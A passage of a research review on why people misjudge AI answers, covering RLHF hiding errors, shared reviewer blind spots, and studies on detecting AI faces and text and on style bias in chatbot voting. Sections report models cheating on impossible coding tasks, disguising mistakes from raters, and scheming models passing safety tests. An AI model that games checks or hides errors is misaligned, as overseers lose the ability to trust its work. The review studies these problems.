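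The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and judges whose choices follow their beliefs, apart from some random noise. It doesn't establish how often the highest-rated behaviour differs from the one with the highest true value, or how much is lost when it does. The amounts in the example are invented, so they show that the problem is possible but not that it is common.

Developers could try to correct for what the judge couldn't see. When Lang and colleagues did this in four simulated cases, the assistant learned the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. The correction failed in the CUDA case above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so developers can't tell from the judge's choices which kind of success the judge would prefer.

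### Errors that reviewers share

On some tasks, a judge who sees everything can still be wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute call a task "crisp" if there is a clear way to check the answer, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if there isn't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The researchers are concerned about fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically flawed.

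Their main example is alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Many researchers hope to hand much of this work to AI agents. The work would have to end in an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers have to decide how much indirect tests reveal about it, and they may get this wrong even if every agent is honest.

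Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If five reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, all five will miss the same error only 0.03% of the time, but if they all have the same blind spot, they will all miss the same 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared blind spots to matter more for AI-generated research than for human research, because agents trained on people's approval will tend to make the mistakes that people overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to a model that it is being tested.

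Even if each piece of research is correct, a shared assumption can mislead people who combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. For example, suppose a safe model would always pass each paper's test and a scheming one would pass half the time. Starting from even odds, ten independent passes reduce the chance of scheming to 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass all ten tests, the chance of scheming after ten passes is about 9%. Reviewers who overlooked this possibility would underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of about 90, even if they checked every paper and found no mistake.

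Errors can be correlated because the agents share training data and reward models, because human reviewers share biases, or because of a research field's methods. Shared errors don't cancel out over many ratings the way random ones tend to. In a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that raters' errors are regular and predictable, so a model that learns their ratings perfectly will learn the errors too.

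*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* is a dialogue about that passage. One participant asks why slightly wrong ratings should lead to catastrophe. The other agrees that small errors everywhere would do little harm, but says the danger comes from situations in which ratings are very far from what people want. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how common such situations are, which the argument alone can't settle.

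Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how strongly reviewers' errors are correlated either, and they accept that many errors in current models' work are fairly easy to catch. Human scientists also share blind spots, but Bowkis and colleagues reply that scientists usually discover their mistakes in later work, whereas a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone notices.

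If reviewers throw out every error they can see, only hidden errors remain, but review alone doesn't increase their number. The number grows only if training makes the model produce more of them, which depends on whether hiding an error is easier than avoiding it.

### When being right is cheaper than looking right

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers paid for measurable results neglect the parts of a job that are hard to measure. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI. An agent divides limited effort between several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the agent will then put too little effort into the others, whichever training method developers use.

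The size of the effect can vary widely. Suppose accuracy and formatting matter equally, each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only formatting. Ideally, the agent would spend half its effort on each. If its behaviour depends half on the evaluation and half on what the developer wants, it spends 80% of its effort on formatting. If the evaluation accounts for only a tenth of its behaviour, it spends 55%. The proof guarantees some distortion, but a shift from 50% to 55% may be too small to worry about much.

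A well-designed score can sometimes prevent the problem even if every cue it uses can be faked. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, consider a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. Studying improves both marks, while cheating improves only the test mark and copying improves only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of study adds 6 points to each mark, and an hour of cheating or copying adds 10 points to one. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If both marks count equally, studying raises the grade more, because an hour of it adds 12 points across the two marks and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 10.

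But if cheating and copying each add 15 points an hour, half an hour of each adds 7.5 points to both marks, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks will make study the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a score can encourage the right kind of effort unless the agent can get equally good results with less effort in some other way.

Related work on people who try to pass an automated test also finds that the difficulty of improving or cheating matters more than the details of the test. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), whether people improve or cheat depends on how much effort each option takes and how well it works, and moving the pass mark changes only which people choose each. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) finds that repeated tests favour real improvement because its benefits last. If people value the next round at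 80% of the present one and keep 80% of any improvement, the effort of improving effectively falls to 36% of the original. This may help less with AI models, because a learned habit of sounding certain lasts as long as a learned skill such as algebra.

For a language model, the selection argument is strongest where correct answers require knowledge the model lacks or work it hasn't done, and a persuasive tone is easy to produce. It is weaker where the model can already find the right answer, because rewarding answers that judges approve of may be enough to make the model give it. It is weakest where an automatic check replaces the judge, as in the first row of the table of 16 answers.

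Checks can also have gaps. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat 45% of the time by default. Passing software tests is only a cue that a program works, though usually a much better one than how the program looks. A proof checker leaves less room for cheating, but someone still has to confirm that it checked the statement they wanted proved.

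One reader of Wentworth's essay objected that he treats RLHF as either a success or a failure, when it both solves problems and hides them. The reader's view was that RLHF could be worth using if it solves enough problems. Wentworth replied that companies would fix the visible problems anyway, so safety researchers gain little by working on a method that fixes only those. His reply is about how researchers should spend their time, and it does not settle whether RLHF does more to solve problems or to hide them.

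### What experiments should find

An experiment to test this view needs tasks whose answers the researcher knows but the judges can't easily check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that an expert can judge reliably and a non-expert can't. The researcher would train a model on the non-experts' approval and compare its answers before and after training.

If the selection argument is right, approval should rise more than accuracy, and the features that judges reward should become more common in wrong answers. The effect should be larger when judges have little time or see only part of the work, and it should nearly disappear when the reward comes from a reliable check. If approval is instead a good enough guide to accuracy, the two should rise together, and judges should approve fewer wrong answers.

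The false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that judges accept, is not enough to decide between these predictions. It can rise because the model has become more persuasive or because it has stopped making obvious mistakes, leaving only subtle ones. The table shows how each could happen with 100 answers.

| | Before training | After: obvious mistakes fixed | After: mistakes better disguised |
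|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong answers that judges accept | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| False approval rate | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The false approval rate doubles in both cases, and sensitivity (d′) falls by the same amount if judges accept right answers as often as before. But judges accept slightly fewer wrong answers in one case and twice as many in the other, so researchers also need to report accuracy and the total number of wrong answers that judges accept. It would also help to look separately at questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training, since a higher approval rate on those can't come from the model correcting its answers to easy questions.

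The other views lead to different predictions. If the available cues were always too weak, d′ should be low before training and stay low. If judges use the wrong cues, teaching them better ones should produce a lasting improvement. On the selection view, that improvement should fade if developers keep training the model on the judges' new verdicts, unless the new cues are hard for the model to produce when its answer is wrong.

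## Can people learn better cues?

Teaching people better cues should make them noticeably more accurate if they have been relying on the wrong ones, but should help little if the cues themselves are weak. Training experiments can therefore help decide between the first two views.

The results of training studies are easy to misread. Suppose a viewer can't tell real faces from fakes and calls 60% of both "real". After a lesson full of convincing fakes, the viewer becomes suspicious and calls only 40% of both "real". The share of fakes the viewer catches rises from 40% to 60%, but sensitivity (d′) is still zero, and only the response bias (c) has changed. A useful course has to raise d′ on material that wasn't in the lesson.

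### Ears, eyebrows and facial marks

The six-minute course on ears and facial marks passed both tests, though the gain was small. Towler and colleagues divided 60 students into three groups of 20. One group took that course. Another learned to rely on the mouth and face shape from a chart that deliberately mislabelled them as the most useful features. The third studied conflict resolution. Everyone matched 84 pairs of faces before the training and a different 84 afterwards.

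The researchers scored the students by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a student gives a randomly chosen matching pair a higher "same person" rating than a randomly chosen mismatched pair. Guessing gives .5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Scores rose from .83 to .88 in the group that learned about ears and marks, but hardly changed in the group that learned about the mouth and face shape (.82 to .83). The conflict-resolution group went from .87 to .85. It started almost as high as the ears-and-marks group finished, so that group may have scored low by chance at first, and some of its gain could be a return towards the average. The students couldn't tell whether their course had worked. Face matching felt easier to 70% of those who had learned the useful features and to 65% of those who had learned the useless ones.

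A larger experiment makes chance a less likely explanation. Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022), in *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, gave the same course to 46 people and the conflict-resolution course to 44. One face in every test pair wore a surgical mask, but the faces in the course did not. The first group's d′ rose from 1.32 to 1.56, while the other group's stayed about the same (1.39 and 1.35). Both groups became readier to answer "same person", so learning to look at ears doesn't explain that shift. The groups' gains did not differ statistically significantly on the area under the curve, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main measure.

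Telling people where to look has given less consistent results. In *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*, 60 students in Qatar matched pairs of Arab faces before and after a brief instruction to compare one feature. Those told to compare eyebrows improved from a d′ of 2.37 to 3.05. Advice to compare eyes made no reliable difference, and advice to compare ears lowered d′ from 2.39 to 1.64. None of the three instructions helped with Caucasian faces. The eyebrow advice worked again in a second experiment with different faces of the students' own race, but Carragher and colleagues could not reproduce the results online with another set of photographs.

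The two lines of research seem to contradict each other about ears. This may be because the course explained the parts of an ear and showed worked examples, whereas the students in Qatar were only told that ears mattered. The photographs also differed. Those used in Qatar were small greyscale images, half of them video stills, and may have shown too little detail for students to compare ears. A feature's validity depends on what the camera recorded, so the best features for one set of pictures may not suit another.

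General advice about how to look at faces has done no better. Megreya (2018), in *Feature-by-feature comparison and holistic processing in unfamiliar face matching*, told 20 students to compare faces one feature at a time, which had no effect. Another 20, told to take in each face as a whole, answered faster but less accurately, and more often mistook two different people for the same person.

Agencies that check identities mostly rely on courses like these. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) reviewed eleven courses from police forces, passport offices, border agencies and a biometrics company. All eleven taught facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison, but only two cited research on how often people make mistakes. The researchers then tested four of the courses against control groups.

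Two one-hour online courses brought no improvement, and neither did a half-day course for 204 staff of an Australian government agency, although 93% of the staff believed they had improved. A three-day course for a British police service raised trainees' scores on a version of the Glasgow test to 93%. After the course, they scored 72% on images like those in their own casework, which paired a clear photograph with a poor one such as a CCTV still. Students who had taken courses already known not to work scored 71%. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* summarises the research on longer courses as showing gains of around 6% or none.

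### Looking for rendering errors

Most courses on AI-generated faces have taught people to look for rendering errors, such as a blurred hairline or mismatched earrings. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, the largest such study in this report, had 664 participants, including 283 super-recognisers (people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces). The AI faces came from StyleGAN3, the successor to the generator used in the first reports of hyperrealism.

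The training took about five minutes. Participants saw six AI faces, each with a caption pointing out what was wrong, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth. They then judged ten faces, learning after each whether they were right, and looked at the six examples again. None of these pictures appeared in the test. In half of the experiment, participants judged one face at a time. In the other half, different participants saw a real face beside an AI one and were asked which was AI. The trained and untrained groups were also different people.

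| | Others, untrained | Others, trained | Super-recognisers, untrained | Super-recognisers, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI faces correctly called AI | 31% | 51% | 41% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | −0.49 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Response bias (c; negative means towards "real") | −0.34 | 0.00 | −0.32 | 0.02 |
| Correct choices when faces appeared in pairs | 42% | 48% | 54% | 64% |

The top row makes the training look more effective than it was, because it leaves out the real faces. Training removed a strong bias towards answering "real". For a judge with each group's average d′ and c, that change alone would produce about half of the super-recognisers' gain and somewhat more than half of the others'. The rest is improved sensitivity. The paired test confirms that sensitivity improved, since a general suspicion of faces can't help anyone choose between two of them. Gains on that test were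 smaller, at 10 percentage points for super-recognisers and 6 for the others.

After training, ordinary viewers no longer tended to judge AI faces as more human than real ones, but they were still guessing. They caught more fakes but also mistook more real faces for AI. A viewer with the group's average values would wrongly call about 46% of real faces AI without training and 51% with it. For super-recognisers, the figure stays at about 37%, so they caught more fakes without mislabelling more real faces.

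Rendering errors can help only when the picture contains them. The researchers point to two earlier experiments on morphs, which blend photographs of two people so that both can use one passport. Robertson and colleagues left blurred hair and jawlines in the pictures and found that training helped. Kramer and colleagues removed those flaws, taught subtler signs such as smooth skin, and found no benefit. The weak-cues view predicts this, at least for the cues in those lessons.

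In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) followed 237 people through two training sessions. One group studied rendering errors, another pressed a button to see three real faces and then an AI face of the same race and sex, as a rough demonstration of how a generator works, and a third did both. The table pools the three groups' results, with d′ and c calculated from the pooled percentages.

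| | Before training | After one session | After two sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI faces correctly called AI | 52% | 71% | 70% |
| Real faces wrongly called AI | 36% | 41% | 43% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Sensitivity nearly doubled after the first session, though some of that gain could come from practice, since the study had no untrained group for comparison. The second session made people more suspicious that faces were AI-generated, but no better at telling them from real ones. Suspicion did the most harm to people who were already good at the task and had studied only rendering errors. They recognised 76% of real faces at the start, 62% after one session and 54% after two. Chen and colleagues think this happened because the lesson on errors showed only AI faces, so these people weren't shown the ordinary flaws in real photographs.

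The training did carry over to faces from another generator. All the AI faces in training came from StyleGAN3, but half of those in the test came from StyleGAN2 and had been chosen for their lack of obvious errors. Judging by the reported percentages, d′ for the StyleGAN2 faces rose from about zero to 0.45 after one session, about the same gain as for StyleGAN3 (0.82 to 1.23). The two generators are closely related and were trained on the same photographs, so this is a fairly easy kind of transfer.

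*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) tested people on faces from a diffusion model as well as from StyleGAN2. About half of the 184 participants had a training session midway through, while the rest had a coffee break. The trained group did moderately better overall because it caught more fakes, but it also rejected more real faces than the control group. The training included advice to check the ears first and then the eyes, based on a ranking that Towler and colleagues had found for face matching. That ranking shows which features distinguish one person from another, and there is no obvious reason why they should also distinguish a person from a generated image.

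Mistaking real photographs for fakes matters more outside the laboratory, where most photographs are real. If 100 of 1,000 profile pictures were AI-generated, a viewer with the pooled error rates of Chen's participants would catch 52 fakes and mistake 324 real pictures for fakes before training. After one session, the viewer would catch 71 fakes and mistake 367 real pictures for fakes. The share of correct answers would fall from about 63% to 60%, even though d′ would almost double. A moderator deciding which accounts to suspend would therefore make more mistakes after the training, unless it also taught how rare fakes are.

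### The cue that super-recognisers use

Super-recognisers gained as much from the lesson on rendering errors as other people did. If they had already been spotting those errors, they should have gained less, so their initial advantage probably came from something else. *Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues, 2026) identified a likely source.

Dolan (2026), in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, reports that researchers tested 36 super-recognisers and 89 motivated volunteers with somewhat above-average skills. Each person judged 200 White faces, half of them AI-generated. The super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the volunteers 50.7%. The researchers also mapped the faces using neural networks built to recognise people. The AI faces lay nearer the centre of the map than the real ones, in line with face-space theory.

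Super-recognisers were more likely to call a face AI the closer it was to average. The other participants didn't show this pattern. They relied heavily on apparent age and tended to assume that older-looking faces were real. In the experiment by Miller and colleagues, averageness was a valid cue that ordinary judges ignored, so this is fairly direct evidence that neglecting a good cue makes people less accurate.

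It lowered their score by only about seven percentage points, though. Super-recognisers apparently weight averageness in the right direction but either don't weight it enough or can't perceive it precisely. Combining the verdicts of eight super-recognisers made them significantly more accurate, whereas combining the volunteers' verdicts did not improve accuracy. Averaging over people removes random error, so the super-recognisers' improvement suggests that each of them had a faint but valid impression. The volunteers had no shared valid impression for averaging to bring out.

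The two groups' scores also overlapped a good deal, and some of the best came from people who were not super-recognisers. When the study appeared in February 2026, the University of New South Wales said the super-recognisers' limited success suggested that people can't easily learn the skill (Gilbert, 2026, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*).

### Training on overall impressions

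Five months later, some of the same researchers reported in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) that people could learn to spot these faces after all. They taught people to notice how a face looks as a whole instead of looking for rendering errors.

The training built on the experiment by Miller and colleagues and drew participants' attention to six qualities of faces, without explicitly telling them how to use these qualities. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* reports that AI faces tend to differ from real ones in all six: they are more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive.

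The main study tested 45 people before and after training, on faces that had not appeared in the lesson. All 45 improved, average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best performers made almost no mistakes. A separate group took the test twice without training, which ruled out practice as the explanation. Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) reports that a team at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the training online with new participants, who improved just as much.

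Accuracy on a balanced test can nearly double only if it starts at or below 50%, and here it probably started below. The judges in Miller's main experiment were right about 43% of the time, so a similar group would have ended up at around 80%. Reversing every answer could explain part of that gain. Someone who scores 43% because they take the evidence to mean the opposite of what it does would then score 57%, about what the super-recognisers achieved. To get from there to 80%, the trainees must also have begun to notice differences they had previously missed, or to weigh several impressions together.

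After training, but not before, Dawel's trainees were more confident when they were more likely to be right. By contrast, people who took the half-day face-matching course thought they had improved when they had not, and Chen's participants became more confident in their judgments of AI faces while making more mistakes about real ones. Confidence that follows accuracy is harder to explain as increased suspicion alone, so it is a good sign that Dawel's trainees had learned to read the evidence.

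Attention to the whole face helped here but hurt the performance of Megreya's students because the two tasks need different information. Two strangers can look alike overall, so telling them apart may depend on a detail such as a mole or the shape of an ear. A generated face can have realistic details and still look suspiciously typical as a whole.

Dawel and colleagues argue that their cues may also stay useful for longer than rendering errors. Developers can fix a malformed ear, but generated faces drift towards the average because of how generators learn. But the team tested only StyleGAN faces, and Dawel told the university that they still needed to find out whether the training works on faces from other generators and how long the benefit lasts.

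The training may not carry over unchanged. Viewers judged the Firefly faces that Ivory and colleagues used to be slightly more likely to stand out in a crowd than real ones, so a trainee who had learned that distinctive faces are human would have been misled by that cue. A fraudster can also generate a hundred faces and choose one with a distinctive feature, such as a crooked nose. Still, a lesson that teaches six cues may still help if one or two stop working.

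The super-recogniser study mentions a different training procedure, by Seabrooke and colleagues (2024), that gave ordinary viewers a large benefit, still present after at least 20 days. This is encouraging evidence that people remember what they learn, but it doesn't show whether the training helps with content from new generators.

### People who use chatbots to write

The most accurate judges of AI text so far had no formal training. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) hired people to read 300 English non-fiction articles, decide whether a person or an AI wrote each one, and explain why. The AI articles came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude.

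Readers who seldom used AI models did little better than chance. The majority vote of five readers who often used them for writing was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. Most of the automatic detectors the researchers tested did worse.

The five relied heavily on words that the models used far more often than people do. They also mentioned qualities that are harder to count, such as how formal, original and clear an article was. Jakesch's readers had instead trusted signs such as family stories and a warm tone.

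The researchers also had a model disguise some of the articles, paraphrasing some and "humanising" others, which means rewriting them to seem less like AI writing. The count of one mistake in 300 includes these disguised articles, so the five readers can't have been depending on a short list of words that a paraphrase would remove.

The majority vote made only one mistake, so it wrongly accused at most one human author. This result is remarkable, but it comes from five people voting together, while a teacher who suspects an essay usually decides alone. The test was also too small to show that false accusations are rare enough for a university. If the true rate of false accusations were 1%, a panel reading 10,000 honest essays would still accuse about 100 students.

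Experience probably helps because people who ask a chatbot for a draft know where it came from, so every request gives them an example of text they know is AI-generated. The comparison can't prove that using chatbots made these readers good at spotting AI text, because people who notice differences in prose style may also be the ones who use chatbots for writing. Their experience was also limited to the models of 2024. Frequent users can keep learning as new models come out, but someone who memorises a list of telltale words from one year may wrongly accuse people of using AI the next.

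### What the results leave of each view

The evidence on StyleGAN faces and AI-written articles supports the view that people fail because they use the wrong cues. In both cases, some people reached high accuracy without any technical aid, while others were guessing on the same material. Ordinary viewers who learned about rendering errors still performed at chance, while those who learned to attend to overall impressions did far better on faces from the same family of generators. Chance performance after training therefore shows only that the cues taught were too weak, and other cues in the picture may still help.

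This view explains less in face matching. Towler estimates that knowing where to look accounts for about half of forensic examiners' advantage over novices. The other half seems to come from judging each feature more precisely, which no short course has successfully taught.

The claim that cues are weak holds mainly for certain cues and material, such as morphs without visible flaws or short self-descriptions. There is less evidence against the claim that cues are short-lived, because researchers have hardly tested it. The most informative experiment for this dispute would test whether training people on one generator's output still works on output from the next, unrelated generator.

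Old lessons can also mislead people. Gilbert reports that much of people's confidence about AI faces rests on distorted teeth and merging glasses. These cues gave fakes away until the generators improved, and people went on trusting them, much as the contamination view describes. A course that teaches the errors generators make this year, without warning that they will go out of date, is likely to leave more people trusting old cues.

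None of the experiments properly tests the fourth view, since no generator in them learned from the trained judges. The closest test is the disguised articles, on which experienced readers still did well. But a paraphrase is a single attempt to escape detection, whereas training a generator against those readers' verdicts would involve thousands of attempts and keep whatever worked.

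## Which surface features sway judgements of correctness?

People can mistake a wrong answer for a correct one because it is long, tidy or confident. We can't tell from the ratings that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed whether people were wrong to prefer long answers, because those answers may also have been better. Websites that rank AI models by public vote have the same problem, and some try to solve it statistically.

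### Length and formatting in public votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. To turn votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength and predicts

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the strengths of the two models. Equally strong models each win half of the votes, and a difference of 1 gives the stronger one 73%.

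A developer could climb this ranking by making a model write longer answers with more headings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction called style control, which adds a term to the prediction:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g × z))

Here z is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and g measures how strongly length is associated with votes. To calculate z, the researchers divide the difference in length by the combined length and standardise the result. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but for almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates g and all the models' strengths together, and includes similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

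Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of votes, while the same advantage in bold text would raise its share by less than one percentage point. When the researchers left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists is probably a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

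Suppose that a model called Ornate wins 55% of its votes against a model called Plain, and that its answers are always one standard deviation longer. A 55% share means a total advantage of 0.20, the natural logarithm of 55/45. Length contributes 0.249, so Ornate's own strength is about 0.05 below Plain's. Ornate would win only 49% of votes if the answers were equally long, so style control ranks it just below Plain instead of just above.

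Some real models moved much further when LMSYS first applied the method in 2024:

| Model | Rank without control | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The corrected ranking may still be wrong, because length and structure often carry real information. LMSYS points out that an answer that sets out its reasoning step by step is longer and may also be better. Style control removes credit for the reasoning as well as the padding. If half of the length effect in the example came from useful content, a fair correction would remove only half of the 0.249, and Ornate would stay ahead with about 52% of votes. We can't tell from the votes how much of the effect should be removed. *Does Sentiment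 Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extends the method to emotional tone and gives a similar warning, since cheerful answers may also be better.

Voters' preference for longer answers also seems to depend on what they need. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on models that can search the web in *Search Arena*. The coefficient for length was 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for questions that asked for a simple fact. People who want a date or a name have less use for a long answer, so the difference suggests voters aren't just rewarding length.

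Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so readers can see how much the correction matters. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began correcting a new set of votes for two biases, one favouring the answer on the left and the other favouring models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Correcting for position is safer than correcting for length because, if the site assigns the sides at random, an answer's position has no connection with its quality.

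### The same answer at different lengths

An experiment can avoid the objection by changing the length of an explanation while keeping the answer the same. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each of their 179 participants in the United States saw a language model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

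The researchers had three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) explain their answers at different lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version, at about nine words, gave the answer and the model's confidence but no reasons. Each question appeared about equally often at each length, so a long explanation was no more likely than a short one to accompany a right answer.

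People trusted short explanations more than none and long explanations more than short ones. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve, which is .5 for guessing, was .54 with long explanations and .57 with no explanation. The models' internal probabilities scored between .75 and .78, so they contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

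Longer explanations therefore made readers more likely to judge an answer right, but barely changed their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If readers had trusted the long explanations because they could follow and check the reasoning, their sensitivity should have risen.

These readers had little chance of checking anything, though. On the exam questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right only 33% of the time. A physicist might learn something from a longer explanation of a physics answer. The result is therefore strongest as evidence about people judging answers in subjects they don't know well, which is probably when they most need a chatbot's help.

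### Confident wording

The same experiment varied how sure the explanations sounded by opening each one with a statement that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure of its answer. Readers' confidence rose at each step, for all three models. Their response was sensible given the words, but the researchers had chosen the wording without regard to whether the answer was right, so it gave no indication of correctness.

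Steyvers and colleagues then picked out the cases in which the stated confidence happened to match the model's internal probability. In those cases, readers told right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the models' ordinary explanations. The contamination view fits this result well, because readers used the wording in the same way throughout, and its value depended on what had produced it. However, the better-matched wording did not improve readers' own answers to the exam questions, because learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one.

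*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) suggests that a confident tone can make people miss mistakes even when they are looking for them. The researchers had language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, either cautiously, as if they barely knew the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it very well. Crowdworkers then marked the factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. Because the change of tone might also have changed the number of real errors, the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

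| Tone the model was told to use | Answers in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more authoritative, the crowdworkers found fewer errors and the researchers found more. In the lens model, tone is a cue that people read in the wrong direction. The researchers may have found fewer errors in the cautious answers partly because those answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The figures in the right-hand column are rough, because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and were not neutral about their own hypothesis. But in the authoritative answers, crowdworkers found less than a tenth as many errors as the researchers did, and sampling error is unlikely to explain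 such a large gap.

Complex language had no such effect. The researchers found somewhat fewer errors in answers full of long words and technical terms than in very simple ones (18.6% versus 25.0%), while the crowdworkers found about the same number in both. If the difference is real, complexity was a slightly useful cue that the crowdworkers did not use.

### Citations and sources

In *Search Arena*, irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning votes as supporting ones, even though readers can follow a citation, which should make it a better cue than tone. Answers with more citations won more votes overall (a coefficient of 0.209). For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while citations that contradicted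 the claim made no detectable difference.

These are correlations, and models that cite many pages may get more votes because they did more thorough research. But that doesn't easily explain why irrelevant citations were associated with as many votes as relevant ones, unless the models that search most also cite most carelessly. The simpler explanation is that many voters saw the links and didn't open them. They may have noticed which sites were linked, since answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse than others and answers that cited technical sites did slightly better.

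Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links and explanations in a controlled experiment with 308 people. They wrote 12 questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. For each question, they used ChatGPT to generate one response supporting the right answer and one supporting the wrong one. They removed the explanation from some responses and added three links to some. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. Each participant saw eight responses, one for each combination of correctness, explanation and links, and decided which answer was right.

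This design addresses the objection about real information differently, by using right and wrong answers with the same features. The results therefore show separately whether a feature helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or just makes them more likely to accept any answer. The last two columns are calculated from the pooled percentages.

| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
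|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Sensitivity starts below zero because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations mainly made people more willing to agree, whether the answer was right or wrong. Links alone raised sensitivity by about half a standard deviation and hardly changed people's readiness to agree. That improvement only brought people from below chance to slightly above it.

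A minority of participants may have produced most of that gain. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 wrote that they had rejected an answer when the linked pages contradicted it. Links also made wrong answers look better. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding links raised participants' average confidence in their final decision from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, and their rating of how well the answer was justified from 2.81 to 3.90. Irrelevant links, like many of those in *Search Arena*, would raise readers' confidence without helping them correct the mistake.

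People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, though they still accepted 69.7% of such answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. The difference suggests that some readers use the content of an explanation when it is easy to check. However, Kim and colleagues did not introduce the contradictions deliberately, so those three questions may have differed from the others in some other way.

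### Dense factual claims

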